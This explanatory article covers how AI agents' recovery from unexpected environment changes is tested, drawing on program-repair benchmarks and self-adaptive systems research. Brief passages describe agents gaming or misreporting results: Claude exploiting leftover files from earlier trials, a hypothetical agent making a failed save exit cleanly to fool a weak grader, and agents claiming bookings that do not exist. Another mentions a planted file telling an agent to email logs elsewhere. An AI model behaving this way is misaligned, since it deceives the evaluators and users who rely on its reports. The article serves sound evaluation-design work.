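# Measuring how well AI agents recover from unexpected environments during long tasks

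## What recovery from an unexpected environment is

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools and reading the results. It may issue hundreds of commands to repair a program or reorganise a database. Almost every command depends on an assumption that the instructions don't state, such as that a folder accepts new files or that a tool takes the same arguments it took an hour ago. Sometimes such an assumption is false and the agent's first plan fails. Recovery means still completing the original task by legitimate means.

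In tests of agents, the environment is everything the agent acts on, including files, programs, web pages and permissions. The harness is the software around the model that passes it tools, observations and memory. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* stresses that anyone who tests "an agent" tests the model and the harness together. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with the agent's reasoning, actions and observations in order. The grader is the check, usually a program, that decides whether the run succeeded. It has to examine the environment as well as the agent's closing message, because an agent can say it booked a flight when the airline's database has no such booking.

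Suppose a user asks an agent to count the errors in some log files and save the counts as summary.csv in the folder /workspace. The agent counts the errors, but when it tries to save the file, it finds that /workspace is read-only. The instructions did not mention this, and the grader still checks /workspace/summary.csv against the correct counts. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use a read-only /workspace as their example in *When Successful Strategies Fail*. They took tasks that an agent had already solved and altered the environments so that the old solution stopped working.

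### The stages of recovery

Singh and colleagues divide the handling of such a change into six stages, and a run can break off at any of them.

| Stage | In the read-only example | How a run can fail here |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the change | The agent issues a command that tries to write to /workspace | The agent spends all its turns on the logs and never tries to save |
| Observing it | The terminal shows the error "Read-only file system" | The agent's script discards error messages, so nothing appears |
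| Recognising it | The agent notes that the write should have worked and did not | The error sits in the middle of a long output, and the agent carries on as if the file existed |
| Diagnosing the cause | The agent works out that the whole disk is read-only | The agent decides that the folder is missing and keeps trying to create it |
| Revising the plan | The agent makes the disk writable, and a test write succeeds | The agent changes the folder's permissions, which does nothing on a read-only disk |
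| Finishing the task | The agent saves the counts and checks the file | The agent stops after the test write and leaves an empty file |

Diagnosis matters because the same symptom can have several causes that need different fixes. If the folder lacks write permission, one command restores it. If the system has mounted the disk as read-only, that command fails too. Either fix is legitimate only if nobody locked the folder on purpose. Singh and colleagues count restoring write access as a valid solution in their example.

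Under these definitions, an error on the screen does not count as recognition, and a different command counts as a revision only if it clears the obstacle. A pass from the grader does not show that the agent understood anything, so the trajectory has to be read as well, which another language model did in this study. The labels for recognition and diagnosis depend on what the agent shows in its reasoning and commands, which probably puts a terse agent at a disadvantage.

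In one altered task, the agent had to start a server in the background, but the environment blocked nohup, the command earlier runs had used for this. Two runs of GPT-5.4-mini met the same error, "Operation not permitted". One read the launch log, identified nohup as the obstacle and started the server without it. The other noticed the change but failed to diagnose it, and kept trying launch commands that contained nohup without ever getting a server running. In a different task, a run of GPT-5.5 built an application, confirmed that the file existed and stopped. An environment setting prevented the application from starting, but the agent never launched it, so the error first appeared during grading.

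Earlier work by Sarathy, Tatiya and colleagues at Tufts University used three broader stages, in which an agent detects a novelty, characterises it and then accommodates it. The six-stage version in effect splits detection into three. This is an improvement because an agent that "did not notice" a problem may have read the error and moved on, which is a lapse of attention, or it may never have touched the folder or may have received no error.

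### What counts as a surprise

An interface surprise is a feature of the environment that contradicts what the agent's plan assumed, without changing the goal. Whether a feature counts as a surprise therefore depends on the agent. *NovPhy* (2023) reports that SAIL-ON, a research programme of the US defence agency DARPA, similarly defined novelty as a violation of implicit or explicit assumptions in an agent's model of the world. *NovelGym* (2024) gives the example of flipping the layout of a space, which causes problems for an agent that navigates by an assumed layout, while one that steers by laser sensors may find nothing new.

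Similarly, the read-only folder surprises only an agent that tries to write there. If the user had left the location open and the agent had picked its home folder, the condition of /workspace would not have mattered. *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) calls changes that do not register as new for the agent "ignored novelty" and notes that ignoring them need not hurt performance.

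A tester therefore cannot list the surprises by inspecting the environment alone. Singh and colleagues represent a task as an instruction I, an environment E and a grader G. They take a trajectory that succeeded in E, find an assumption that its success depended on, and replace E with a version E′ where that assumption is false, keeping I and G the same.

Recovery depends partly on when the environment changed. If the folder was read-only before the agent arrived, one early test write would expose the problem. But the folder may accept a first file and reject the second because another program changed something in between. The assumption was then true when the agent checked it, so the agent has to doubt something it saw for itself. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, describe an agent that reorganises files while a cloud-sync program renames and moves the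 folders. The agent treats the "file not found" errors as temporary glitches and keeps placing files according to an outdated picture of the disk. *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning* accordingly includes two tasks in the problem: finding out when the environment changed and finding what revised expertise restores performance.

Some surprises are silent failures, which produce a normal-looking but wrong result instead of an error message. If the logs in the running example used an unexpected text encoding, a search for the word ERROR would return a count of zero. Singh and colleagues built this change into one task, and in one run, GPT-5.5 repeated the search, got zeros again and concluded that the words were absent.

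Not every failed write is an interface surprise. If the agent misspells the folder's name, or removed the write permission itself ten steps earlier, it caused the failure. If the user writes "put" instead of "save", only the instruction has changed. If someone plants a file containing instructions to email the logs elsewhere, the agent faces an opponent who, unlike a read-only disk, can adapt to its defences. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores tool faults, altered formats and interfaces, and reworded instructions separately, and excludes deliberate attacks.

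These categories can overlap. Wang and colleagues separate environment disturbances from false assumptions, instruction errors and accumulated mistakes, but they allow a failed run to have several labels. For example, they class an agent's expectation that every database table has a created_at column as a false assumption, but a missing column is also an unexpected environment for an agent whose plan relied on it. In practice, telling the two apart requires judging whether the agent had good grounds for its assumption.

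### Why long tasks make recovery matter more

The ability to recover matters more on longer tasks, because the environment has more chances to differ from the plan. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of a surprise that defeats the plan. An agent then meets at least one such surprise on about 10% of 10-step tasks and 63% of 100-step tasks. If the chance of a surprise at each step is q and the chance of recovering from each surprise is r, the chance of finishing an n-step task is (1 − q(1 − r))ⁿ. On 10-step tasks, an agent that never recovers finishes 90% of its runs, and one that recovers nine times out of ten finishes 99%. On 100-step tasks, the figures are 37% and 90%.

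This arithmetic treats every step as equally risky and every surprise as independent, so the hazard rate, the chance of fatal failure per unit of task length, stays constant. Real tasks may not fit these assumptions, partly because an early error can affect later steps. An agent that overlooks the failed write may build a chart from summary.csv, then a report around the chart. By the time it notices, it has to redo the file, the chart and the report, and it may have forgotten how they depend on one another. Wang and colleagues describe a database case in which an early table omits the filter for deleted records and inflates every later analysis that uses it.

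The same researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, two models from 2025, on tasks lengthened by adding subtasks. Success declined gradually at first and then dropped sharply in web browsing, operating-system work, databases and simulated robotics. Planning errors and forgotten instructions explain a good part of the drop, so the drop is evidence that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but only weak evidence about how well they recover.

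Step counts are hard to compare across kinds of work, so researchers often measure task length in human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates it by fitting a curve to the agent's successes on tasks whose human completion times are known. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the time horizon measures how difficult a task the agent can complete, not how long it can work alone. The page also includes a May 2026 warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's set of tasks.

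### What an ideal test needs

To measure recovery rather than general competence, a tester has to know what the unexpected change is. Otherwise no one can tell from a trajectory whether the agent encountered the change, noticed it or understood it. A tester who knows the change can also run the old solution in the altered environment to confirm that it now fails.

The task must still be solvable, which can be shown with a reference solution that passes the grader in the altered environment. Anthropic advises that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is most likely broken. Impossible tasks can also reward giving up. *τ-bench* (2024), a test of customer-service agents, includes requests that the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues,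 2025) reports that a program that only returned empty responses passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, while an agent running on GPT-4o passed 35%.

If an agent succeeds in 60% of its runs with the read-only folder, it may be bad at recovering, or it may just be bad at counting log entries. To distinguish these explanations, evaluators can pair the task with an ordinary version that has the same goal and grader but no surprise. The adaptation gap is the success rate on the ordinary version minus the rate on the version with the surprise. Rabanser and colleagues instead divide the rate with the surprise by the ordinary rate. A fall from 90% to 70% and a fall from 30% to 10% both give a gap of 20 percentage points, but the ratio is 78% for the first agent and 33% for the second. Reporting both success rates lets readers calculate either measure.

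The grader must accept any valid route to recovery. An agent might remount the disk or replace the old folder with a writable one, and a grader that looked for one particular command would fail recoveries the tester had not anticipated. Anthropic recommends grading what the agent produced rather than the path it took, and describes a flight-booking task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy, served the customer better and failed the test as written. Zhu and colleagues recommend in their checklist that graders allow for every end state a successful run could reach. Some routes are not valid, though, and they also recommend inspecting parts of the environment unrelated to the task, where an agent may have done damage.

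One run per task is too few. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and the variation persisted when they set the model's sampling randomness to zero. Runs typically began to differ within the first few percent of their text. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of its combinations of task and agent configuration finished in some runs and not in others. The adaptation gap is the difference between two noisy scores, so it contains noise from both. If each score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the errors are independent, the gap has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Every run also needs a clean start. Anthropic caught Claude gaining an advantage from the file history of previous trials, and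 in a test of recovery such leftovers could reveal the surprise.

Testers summarise repeated runs with pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed. *τ-bench* introduced pass^k. To estimate it from n runs with c successes, testers divide the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes by the number of ways to choose k from all n, then average the result over tasks. Eight successes in ten runs on one task give a pass^5 of 56/252, or 22%.

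Reporting both pass@1 and pass^5 distinguishes agents that have the same pass@1 but differ in consistency. An agent that always recovers from half the surprises in a test and never from the other half scores 50% on both. An agent with an independent 50% chance of recovering on each attempt has the same pass@1 but a pass^5 of about 3%. Actual agents fall in between. METR found that, among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

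## Program repair benchmarks as a model for testing recovery

Researchers in automated program repair build software that fixes bugs in other software. Their benchmarks contain most of what a test of recovery needs, including a known fault, a reference solution and an automatic grader. Researchers have also spent more than a decade learning how such graders fail.

### The parts of a repair benchmark

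*Bugs.jar*, a collection of bugs from large Java projects, requires each bug to come with the faulty version of the program, a bug report, a set of tests and the developer's own patch. At least one test must fail because of the bug, and at least one other must already pass, to guard against regression (damage to features that used to work). The developer's patch must pass every test, which shows that the task is solvable.

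*Defects4J* (Just, Jalali and Ernst, 2014) presented a database of real Java bugs because researchers found such bugs hard to extract and reproduce, and often planted artificial ones instead. A companion paper, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014), describes the extraction. The team began with 1,179 changes that developers of five Java programs had labelled as bug fixes. Only 836 of the before-and-after pairs compiled. A test reproduced the fault in 437 of them, and the team could separate the fix from unrelated edits in 357. For each of these, they put only the bug back into the fixed program, so that the two versions differed in nothing else. Paired tasks for testing recovery likewise have two versions that differ only in whether the surprise is present.

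SWE-bench brought this format to language models in 2023. Each task gives the model an issue from one of 12 open-source Python projects and the code as it stood before the fix. The model never sees the tests. Its patch succeeds if the tests that used to fail now pass and the regression tests still pass. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers on each, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

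### Where SWE-bench stands in 2026

The best published score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% over six months when OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites problems with the tests and the training data. Engineers examined 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. For example, one task's tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions. The percentage does not apply to the whole benchmark, because the sample consisted of tasks that models struggled with, but the roughly 82 flawed tasks alone make up 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

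Models had seen some of the answers in their training data. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for certain tasks. On one task from the web framework Django, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from later release notes that the hidden tests required but the description did not. A published test of recovery would have the same weakness, since the read-only folder would not be unexpected to an agent whose training data described it.

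OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, with longer tasks. Scores on it rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests required details that the prompt left out, while others checked so little that incomplete fixes passed. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a task that a correct solution fails because its tests came from a version of the software in which the operator "is not one of" behaved like "is one of".

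The company Datacurve tried to measure both kinds of grading error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve drew 30 SWE-bench Pro tasks at random, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. The benchmark's graders accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. These rates depend on the judge being right, but OpenAI's audit also found that the tests err in both directions. A gap of a few points between two agents on either benchmark is therefore weak evidence about which one repairs software better.

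### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Repair researchers call a patch plausible if it passes all the tests and correct if it removes the fault. They learned this distinction from GenProg, a tool that searches for patches by deleting code and copying in lines from elsewhere in the same program. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs in C programs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined those patches in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*. For 37 of the 55 bugs, no reported patch produced the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some tests checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, the usual signal of success, and ignored what it had printed. GenProg had a correct patch for just 2 of the 105 bugs, and 104 of its 110 plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality.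 Qi and colleagues also built a tool that could only remove functionality. It found plausible patches for 27 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. When they reran GenProg with corrected and stronger tests on the bugs it had patched wrongly, it produced no patches.

The same trick would work on a poorly designed test of recovery. In the read-only folder example, an agent could change its script to keep running after a failed save. The script would then exit with code 0 without saving any counts, and a grader that checked only the exit code would record a recovery. Checking that summary.csv exists would be better, but an empty file would still pass.

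Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), measured how far such patches fall short. They collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs that students had written for a C course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated by a tool from a reference solution. GenProg built its patches using the instructor's tests, and the researchers then ran the patches on the other suite. The median patch passed all of the instructor's tests and 75% of the generated ones. Programs that already passed most of their tests were more likely to get worse than better. The students also overfitted to the tests when they fixed their own programs, so the problem is not limited to crude search tools.

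Language models write far better patches than GenProg did, but weak tests still let wrong ones through. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng et al., 2026) compares the evidence from 33 studies. In one of them, PatchDiff, researchers ran all of the projects' available developer tests on 877 patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 68 (8%) failed. The researchers also compared each patch with the reference patch on newly generated inputs and found suspicious differences in 260. They inspected 77 of those by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. They couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify what the program should do.

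Two other audits in 2026 arrived at higher figures. *SWE-ABS* (2026) adds tests for code that the old tests never ran, then more tests to catch deliberately wrong patches that the suite had missed. The strengthened suite rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had previously passed, or 20%. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an adversarial auditor wrote new tests for each passing patch, and these overturned 26.8% of them. A new test counted only if the reference patch passed it and the agent's patch failed it. That rule makes the reference patch the definition of correct, so some of the overturned patches may be valid alternatives. The SWE-ABS team found the same problem before their main evaluation, when new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks depended on particular behaviour of the reference patch, and they revised or removed those tests. PatchDiff's 8% is the hardest figure to dispute, because it comes from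 tests that the projects' own developers wrote.

An agent's own checks don't solve the problem either. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which models wrote patches and a separate tool generated tests for them. Among patches that passed the generated tests, 22% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33% of GPT-4o's failed the hidden tests. After the models used the generated tests to revise their patches, more patches passed those tests, but the share of passing patches that failed the hidden tests rose to 25% and 36%. These are old models, and the experiment covers one way of revising patches. Even so, a trajectory that ends with "all checks pass" should be graded by checks that the agent could not tune its work to.

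Human judgement is a useful but noisy backstop. In another study that Wu and colleagues cover, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five opinions on each, and all five agreed on only 62% of them.

### Artificial faults and real ones

In most tests of recovery, researchers plant the surprises. Software testing researchers have long disputed whether planted faults can stand in for real ones. They usually plant faults by generating mutants, which are copies of the program that each have one small automatic change, such as a different comparison operator or a missing statement. They then score a test suite by the share of mutants it detects.

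Just and colleagues checked this practice against their 357 real faults, using about 230,000 mutants. For each real fault, they compared the developers' test suite with and without a test that exposed the fault. If mutants are a good substitute, the suite with that test should catch more mutants. It did for 73% of the real faults. Of the remaining 95 faults, 32 would have needed stronger or additional kinds of mutation, such as swapping two arguments of the same type. For the other 63, the researchers found no suitable kind of mutation.

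Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) objected in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* that this work had ignored the size of the test suites. A bigger suite catches more mutants and more real faults because it has more tests. When they held size constant, the correlation between mutants caught and real faults caught became weak. Fewer than 1% of the mutants behaved like the real faults, so the rest mostly added noise to the score. Still, the suites with the highest mutation scores found significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. Mutants therefore seem more useful for improving a test suite than for predicting how many real faults it will catch.

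Faults planted by hand may be worse substitutes for real faults than mutants are. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resembled real faults, whereas hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. But Papadakis and colleagues note that the evidence on real faults came from only 38 faults in one C program of about 5,000 lines. They add that a later study of the same program and faults found only a weak correlation for mutants as well.

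This suggests that scores on artificial surprises are better used to find agents' weaknesses than to predict their performance in ordinary use. Testing a hundred variations on a locked folder may reveal little more than testing the first few. Singh and colleagues design each surprise to defeat a particular successful run. Such surprises could well be harder than the ones agents usually meet, in which case the adaptation gap would overstate how much surprises reduce performance in ordinary use. The gap could also understate this effect if the designer leaves out kinds of surprise that are common in practice.

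One could test this by comparing agents' results on surprises collected from real use with their results on the artificial ones. But general competence would confound the comparison, as suite size did in the mutant studies. Stronger agents will tend to do better on both sets, so a raw correlation would prove little. The comparison has to be among agents with similar success rates on the ordinary tasks.

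### Broken dependencies

Broken dependencies are the closest match in this literature to an interface surprise. Most programs rely on libraries that other people maintain. When a new version of a library removes or changes a function, programs that call it can fail even though their own code and purpose are the same. *BUMP* (2024) collects 571 such updates from 153 Java projects and packages them so that the build fails in the same way on different machines and in later years. *Breaking-Good* (2024) reports that 243 of these are compilation failures, which are comparatively easy to fix because a compiler normally identifies the offending line.

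*Update from Hell* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) turns upgrades like these into tasks for coding agents. In one task, the file-search library glob moves from version 8 to version 10, and the project's call to glob.sync has to become globSync. The agent receives the project as it was before the upgrade and an instruction to upgrade the library, with no hint of what will break. To check that the upgrade causes the failure, Luo and colleagues run every candidate task in four states and keep it only if all four give the required result.

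| State of the project | Required result | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Old library, old code | Pass | The project worked before the upgrade |
| New library, old code, hidden tests | Fail | The upgrade breaks something that the tests detect |
| New library, developer's repair, hidden tests | Pass | The task is solvable |
| Old library, developer's repair, hidden tests | Fail | An agent cannot pass by making the repair and skipping the upgrade |

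Only 203 of 4,660 candidates passed this and the earlier filters. The first three rows would suit a test of recovery almost unchanged, with the old successful solution in place of the old code. The fourth would not, because a good recovery may also work in the ordinary environment. For example, an agent that writes its file to a temporary folder and then moves it into place has done nothing wrong, even if the precaution was unnecessary.

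The best combination, GPT-5.5 in the Copilot CLI harness, solved 100 of the 203 tasks. The same model solved only 70 in Claude Code, so a good part of the score depends on the software around the model. Agents often updated some of the affected files and missed others. In terms of the six stages, they had recognised the problem and revised the plan, but not for every file that needed it.

Some upgrades break software in ways that are not immediately visible. Luo and colleagues mention an automated upgrade at Spotify that passed the company's safety checks and then failed in front of users. *Accepted but Wrong* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how often a check accepts a bad repair after an upgrade. It uses 73 small tasks written around 60 documented changes in the programming language Python, the JavaScript system Node.js and the database SQLite. Each task has a procedure that met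 a business requirement on the old version and must still meet it on the new one. In 25 tasks the change is silent, meaning that every call succeeds but the result differs. For example, one change makes a label print as 3 instead of Priority.HIGH.

In the main experiment, each repair was chosen from a fixed menu of code fragments. This is artificial, but it let Chen and colleagues run every possible repair and count exactly how many wrong ones each check accepted. They compared a check that used only typical inputs with checks that added inputs chosen to expose the documented change. One version added one edge case the researchers wrote from the release notes. Another added up to three inputs from GPT-5.6-luna, a low-cost OpenAI model that saw the release notes and the requirement but none of the possible repairs.

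| Inputs in the check | Wrong repairs accepted, all tasks | Silent changes | Changes with explicit errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical inputs only | 41.0% | 57.1% | 29.7% |
| Plus one edge case from the researchers | 6.5% | 8.0% | 5.3% |
| Plus up to three inputs from the model | 7.0% | 9.1% | 5.5% |

The improvement had little downside, as each check blocked only 1% of correct repairs. Another result from the experiment is even more relevant to recovery. With typical inputs, the old procedure visibly failed in only 34 of the 52 tasks that Chen and colleagues used for the final comparison. In the other 18, running the usual check after the upgrade would have shown no sign that anything needed repair.

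The edge case also helped when models chose the repairs. Out of 456 attempts each, the number of wrong repairs that passed the check fell from 98 to 24 for Qwen3-8B and from 71 to 8 for gpt-oss-20b, with no drop in correct completions. Tests that the models wrote for themselves helped less, and none of those improvements was statistically significant. In a further experiment, models wrote whole programs instead of choosing repairs from a menu. Among gpt-oss-20b's wrong programs that ran cleanly on the typical input, the share that passed the check fell from 52% to 11%. GPT-5.6-luna wrote few wrong programs, but 48% of them still passed with the edge case, so a stronger model's mistakes may be rarer but harder to catch.

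Chen and colleagues also asked the model that supplied extra inputs to flag any that no longer required the old output, planning to discard those as unfair. But the model disproportionately flagged the inputs that revealed the change, and discarding the flagged inputs raised the share of wrong repairs accepted from 7.0% to 15.7%. The model had mistaken a change in the environment for a change in the goal. An agent that makes this mistake during a task may accept a wrong result as correct.

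### A surprised agent gets no bug report

In all these benchmarks, the agent is told that something needs fixing. SWE-bench supplies a description of the problem, and the repair is the whole task. Luo and colleagues hide the breakage but ask for the upgrade that causes it. Chen and colleagues show the models the relevant release notes. The agent counting errors in log files, however, has been told nothing about the disk and has to discover the obstacle while working on something else. A repair score is therefore evidence of how well an agent diagnoses a fault, revises its approach and finishes the task, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent would have noticed the fault unprompted, especially when a tool fails silently.

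A repair task also begins with a clean copy of the project, whereas a surprise during a long task can come after hours of work, some of which already depends on a false assumption about the environment. A repair agent has permission to edit the faulty code, but an agent that finds a folder locked has to work out whether it may unlock it.

Research on repairing programs while they run comes closer to this situation, because the program must get through a failure and continue its work without waiting for a developer. Qi and colleagues discuss ClearView, which observes successful runs, learns conditions that hold in them, and patches the program to restore those conditions when an attack or a defect would otherwise be fatal. It successfully patched 9 of 10 security vulnerabilities, and at least 4 of the patches were correct, so here too a program can survive a fault without a correct fix. Another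 tool, RCV, handles divisions by zero and attempts to use missing data. For most of 18 known defects, the program then behaved exactly like a version its developers had patched. This is a stricter standard than survival, and a test of agents could adopt it by comparing the final environment with that of a run that met no surprise. Both tools, however, respond to failures that a machine can detect without knowing the purpose of the work. Such detection would miss a search that returns zero errors because the logs use an unexpected encoding.

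## How research on self-adaptive systems measures recovery over time

Grading an agent at the end of a task shows whether it recovered, but not how long it was stuck or how much work it lost. Testers have to track performance over time to find that out. Researchers who study self-adaptive systems (programs that adjust themselves while they run) have developed several measures for this.

### The control loop

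*ActivFORMS* (Weyns and Iftikhar, 2019) describes the classic example of a self-adaptive system as a cloud platform that adds and removes capacity to keep its clients' applications running steadily at the lowest cost. Weyns and Iftikhar divide such a system into two parts. The managed system does the work that users want, and the managing system adjusts it through a loop with four functions: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. The functions share a store of knowledge, so researchers call the loop MAPE-K.

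*POLARIS* (Pandey, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overloaded website. During a surge in traffic, monitoring shows an average response time of 900 milliseconds, and analysis shows that this exceeds the limit of 750. The site can start another server, which takes a minute, or immediately leave out some optional content, such as advertisements. The first plan is to show optional content on only 70% of requests. Once the crisis has passed, a simulation predicts that a second server would let the site restore all of the content without exceeding the limit, so the loop adds the server. An agent that finds a folder read-only goes through a similar cycle.

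| Part of the loop | Website in a traffic surge | Agent with a read-only folder |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Measures response times continuously | Reads the error from its own failed command |
| Analyse | Compares the response time with the limit | Works out that the whole disk is read-only |
| Plan | Chooses between less content and more servers | Chooses between remounting the disk and asking the user |
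| Execute | Changes the content setting or starts a server | Runs the command and saves the file |
| Knowledge | Past readings and a model of the servers | The trajectory so far, any saved notes and the model's training |

The comparison is limited because a website's monitor keeps running regardless of what the other parts are doing, while an agent sees only what its own actions return. One model also performs every function in the agent's loop, along with the task itself, so a tester can't replace the planner and keep the monitor, and has to infer from the trajectory which function failed.

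Weyns and Iftikhar assume that engineers know what the adaptation should achieve, such as a maximum response time, that the system has a limited number of possible configurations, and that its environment changes much more slowly than the system can adapt. By contrast, a user who asks an AI agent for summary.csv sets no limit on failed writes, and the agent can respond to a failure with almost any command. The agent has to infer from the task which deviations matter, which is especially hard when a tool returns a wrong result without an error.

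Some systems survive faults without diagnosing them. *On the Constituent Attributes of Software and Organisational Resilience* (De Florio, 2013) describes a design that runs the same calculation on several copies of a program and takes the majority answer. With five copies, two can fail and the answer is still right. A harness that quietly repeats failed tool calls can similarly hide a fault from the model. Passing the run is then no evidence that the model can recover, so testers need to record whether the model or the harness dealt with the problem.

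### Measuring the dip

When performance is plotted against time, a disruption appears as a dip. *RESMETRIC* (Koenig, Carwehl and Imrie, 2025) presents a tool that calculates measures of such dips from any record of performance. Suppose two agents normally finish 10 subtasks an hour and then meet the same disruption. Agent A finishes none for half an hour, manages 5 an hour for the next hour and then returns to 10. Agent B drops to 8 an hour and is still at 8 five hours later.

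| Measure | Definition | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth of the drop | Normal level minus lowest level | 10 an hour | 2 an hour |
| Time to settle | Time until performance is steady again | 1.5 hours | None, as it is steady at 8 from the start |
| Level regained | New steady level as a share of the normal level | 100% | 80% |
| Lost performance | Total shortfall over the five hours | 10 subtasks | 10 subtasks |

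Lost performance is the area between the normal level and the actual curve. If P₀ is the normal level, P(t) is the level at time t, and the observation lasts from the surprise at time 0 until time T, then:

lost performance = ∫₀ᵀ (P₀ − P(t)) dt

This gives 10 × 0.5 + 5 × 1 = 10 subtasks for agent A and 2 × 5 = 10 for agent B. Koenig and colleagues warn that a deep, short dip and a shallow, long one can have the same area. Here the areas are equal even though only A has returned to its normal pace.

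The choice of T also matters. After ten hours, A has still lost 10 subtasks, but B has lost 20. If 20 subtasks remain when the surprise occurs, B finishes in 2.5 hours and A in 3. With 40 left, both finish in five hours, and with 80 left, A finishes an hour earlier. The longer the remaining task, the more the level an agent regains matters. Both agents might still complete the job, which would count as recovery for both, but the curve also shows how much work each lost.

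A short settling time can be misleading, as agent B shows. *Context-Aware Proactive Self-Adaptation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case from a simulated smart room. When the occupant goes to sleep, the target for the lights falls from 100 to 0. A standard controller that ignored the occupant's activity left the lights at 100, yet it counted as stable and settled in one time step, the same as an improved controller that came within 10 of the target. Unlike this test, an interface surprise leaves the goal unchanged, but an agent can also respond to one by settling into a steady routine that produces the wrong result.

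Control engineers also measure overshoot, which usually means how far a correction goes past its target. For example, a website that starts six servers when it needs one has overshot. An agent that finds one locked folder and then tests every folder before every write for the rest of the task has arguably overshot too. Chen, Li and colleagues define overshoot more broadly as the largest error before the system settles, which also covers the depth of the initial drop.

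It seems better to report these measures separately than to combine them into one score. Koenig and colleagues' tool includes a combined score, which multiplies the lowest level, the degree of recovery, the steepness of the recovery relative to the fall, and a term that shrinks as the loss grows. But they point out that the steepness ratio has no upper limit, while the lowest level and the degree of recovery cannot exceed 1, so multiplying them gives the parts unintended weights. It also helps to check how terms are defined, because Koenig and colleagues use "recovery rate" to mean 1 divided by the length of the dip, not the share of runs that dealt with a fault.

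Where a dip begins and ends depends partly on the method chosen to find it. The tool can look for stretches between two peaks, stretches below a threshold, or departures from steady periods identified by fitting straight lines. Koenig and colleagues tried it on four programs that classify gases from sensor readings. For one program, the first method found several dips and the third found only one. They also calculated antifragility, the tendency to cope better with each successive disruption. The program that never updated itself scored highest under both methods, even though its accuracy worsened over time and never reached 80%. An agent could likewise score well on a measure of improvement because it started badly.

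### What a recovery curve needs from a test of agents

In normal operation, conditions may change again before a self-adaptive system has settled after the previous change. Chen, Li and colleagues therefore ran a separate test in which conditions changed once, at a known time. Testers of agents can do the same, but should measure recovery time from when the agent first encounters the change. If a folder becomes read-only at ten o'clock and the agent first tries to save to it at eleven, the change has not affected its work during that hour.

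A busy website also handles so many requests that its performance can be measured at almost any moment, whereas an agent may work for three hours and produce one file. A recovery curve is therefore most useful for agent tasks with many similar parts that a grader can check separately, such as converting several hundred records.

The grader should count only correct subtasks. If an unexpected text encoding makes every search return zero, an agent can keep reporting 10 finished subtasks an hour, and a curve based on its reports will show no dip, even though the number of correct subtasks falls to zero as soon as the failure begins. If the agent later discovers the mistake and repeats the work, the loss should also include the time spent redoing it.

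Finally, the tester needs a normal level to compare with, and one ordinary run is a poor estimate of it. If ordinary runs range from 7 to 13 subtasks an hour, agent B's 8 an hour could be due to chance. With paired tasks, the tester can average the curves from repeated runs of each version and measure the area between the averages. The adaptation gap compares only the success rates of the same two sets of runs. The horizontal axis can also show units other than hours. Some experiments with failing tools count the extra tool calls needed for recovery, which removes the effect of a slow server.

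### Shared test systems

Researchers used to run many of these experiments on real web servers. In *SWIM*, Moreno, Schmerl and Garlan write that real servers are costly to set up, that the experiments take a long time, and that nobody can reproduce the conditions exactly to compare two methods. Their alternative, also called SWIM, simulates a website and lets an outside controller add servers or reduce optional content. The field's public list, *Self-Adaptive Systems Artifacts and Model Problems*, includes many other shared systems, such as a video encoder and a simulator of underwater vehicles. Another shared system, DeltaIoT, is a network of wireless sensors whose controller is meant to limit message loss and energy use.

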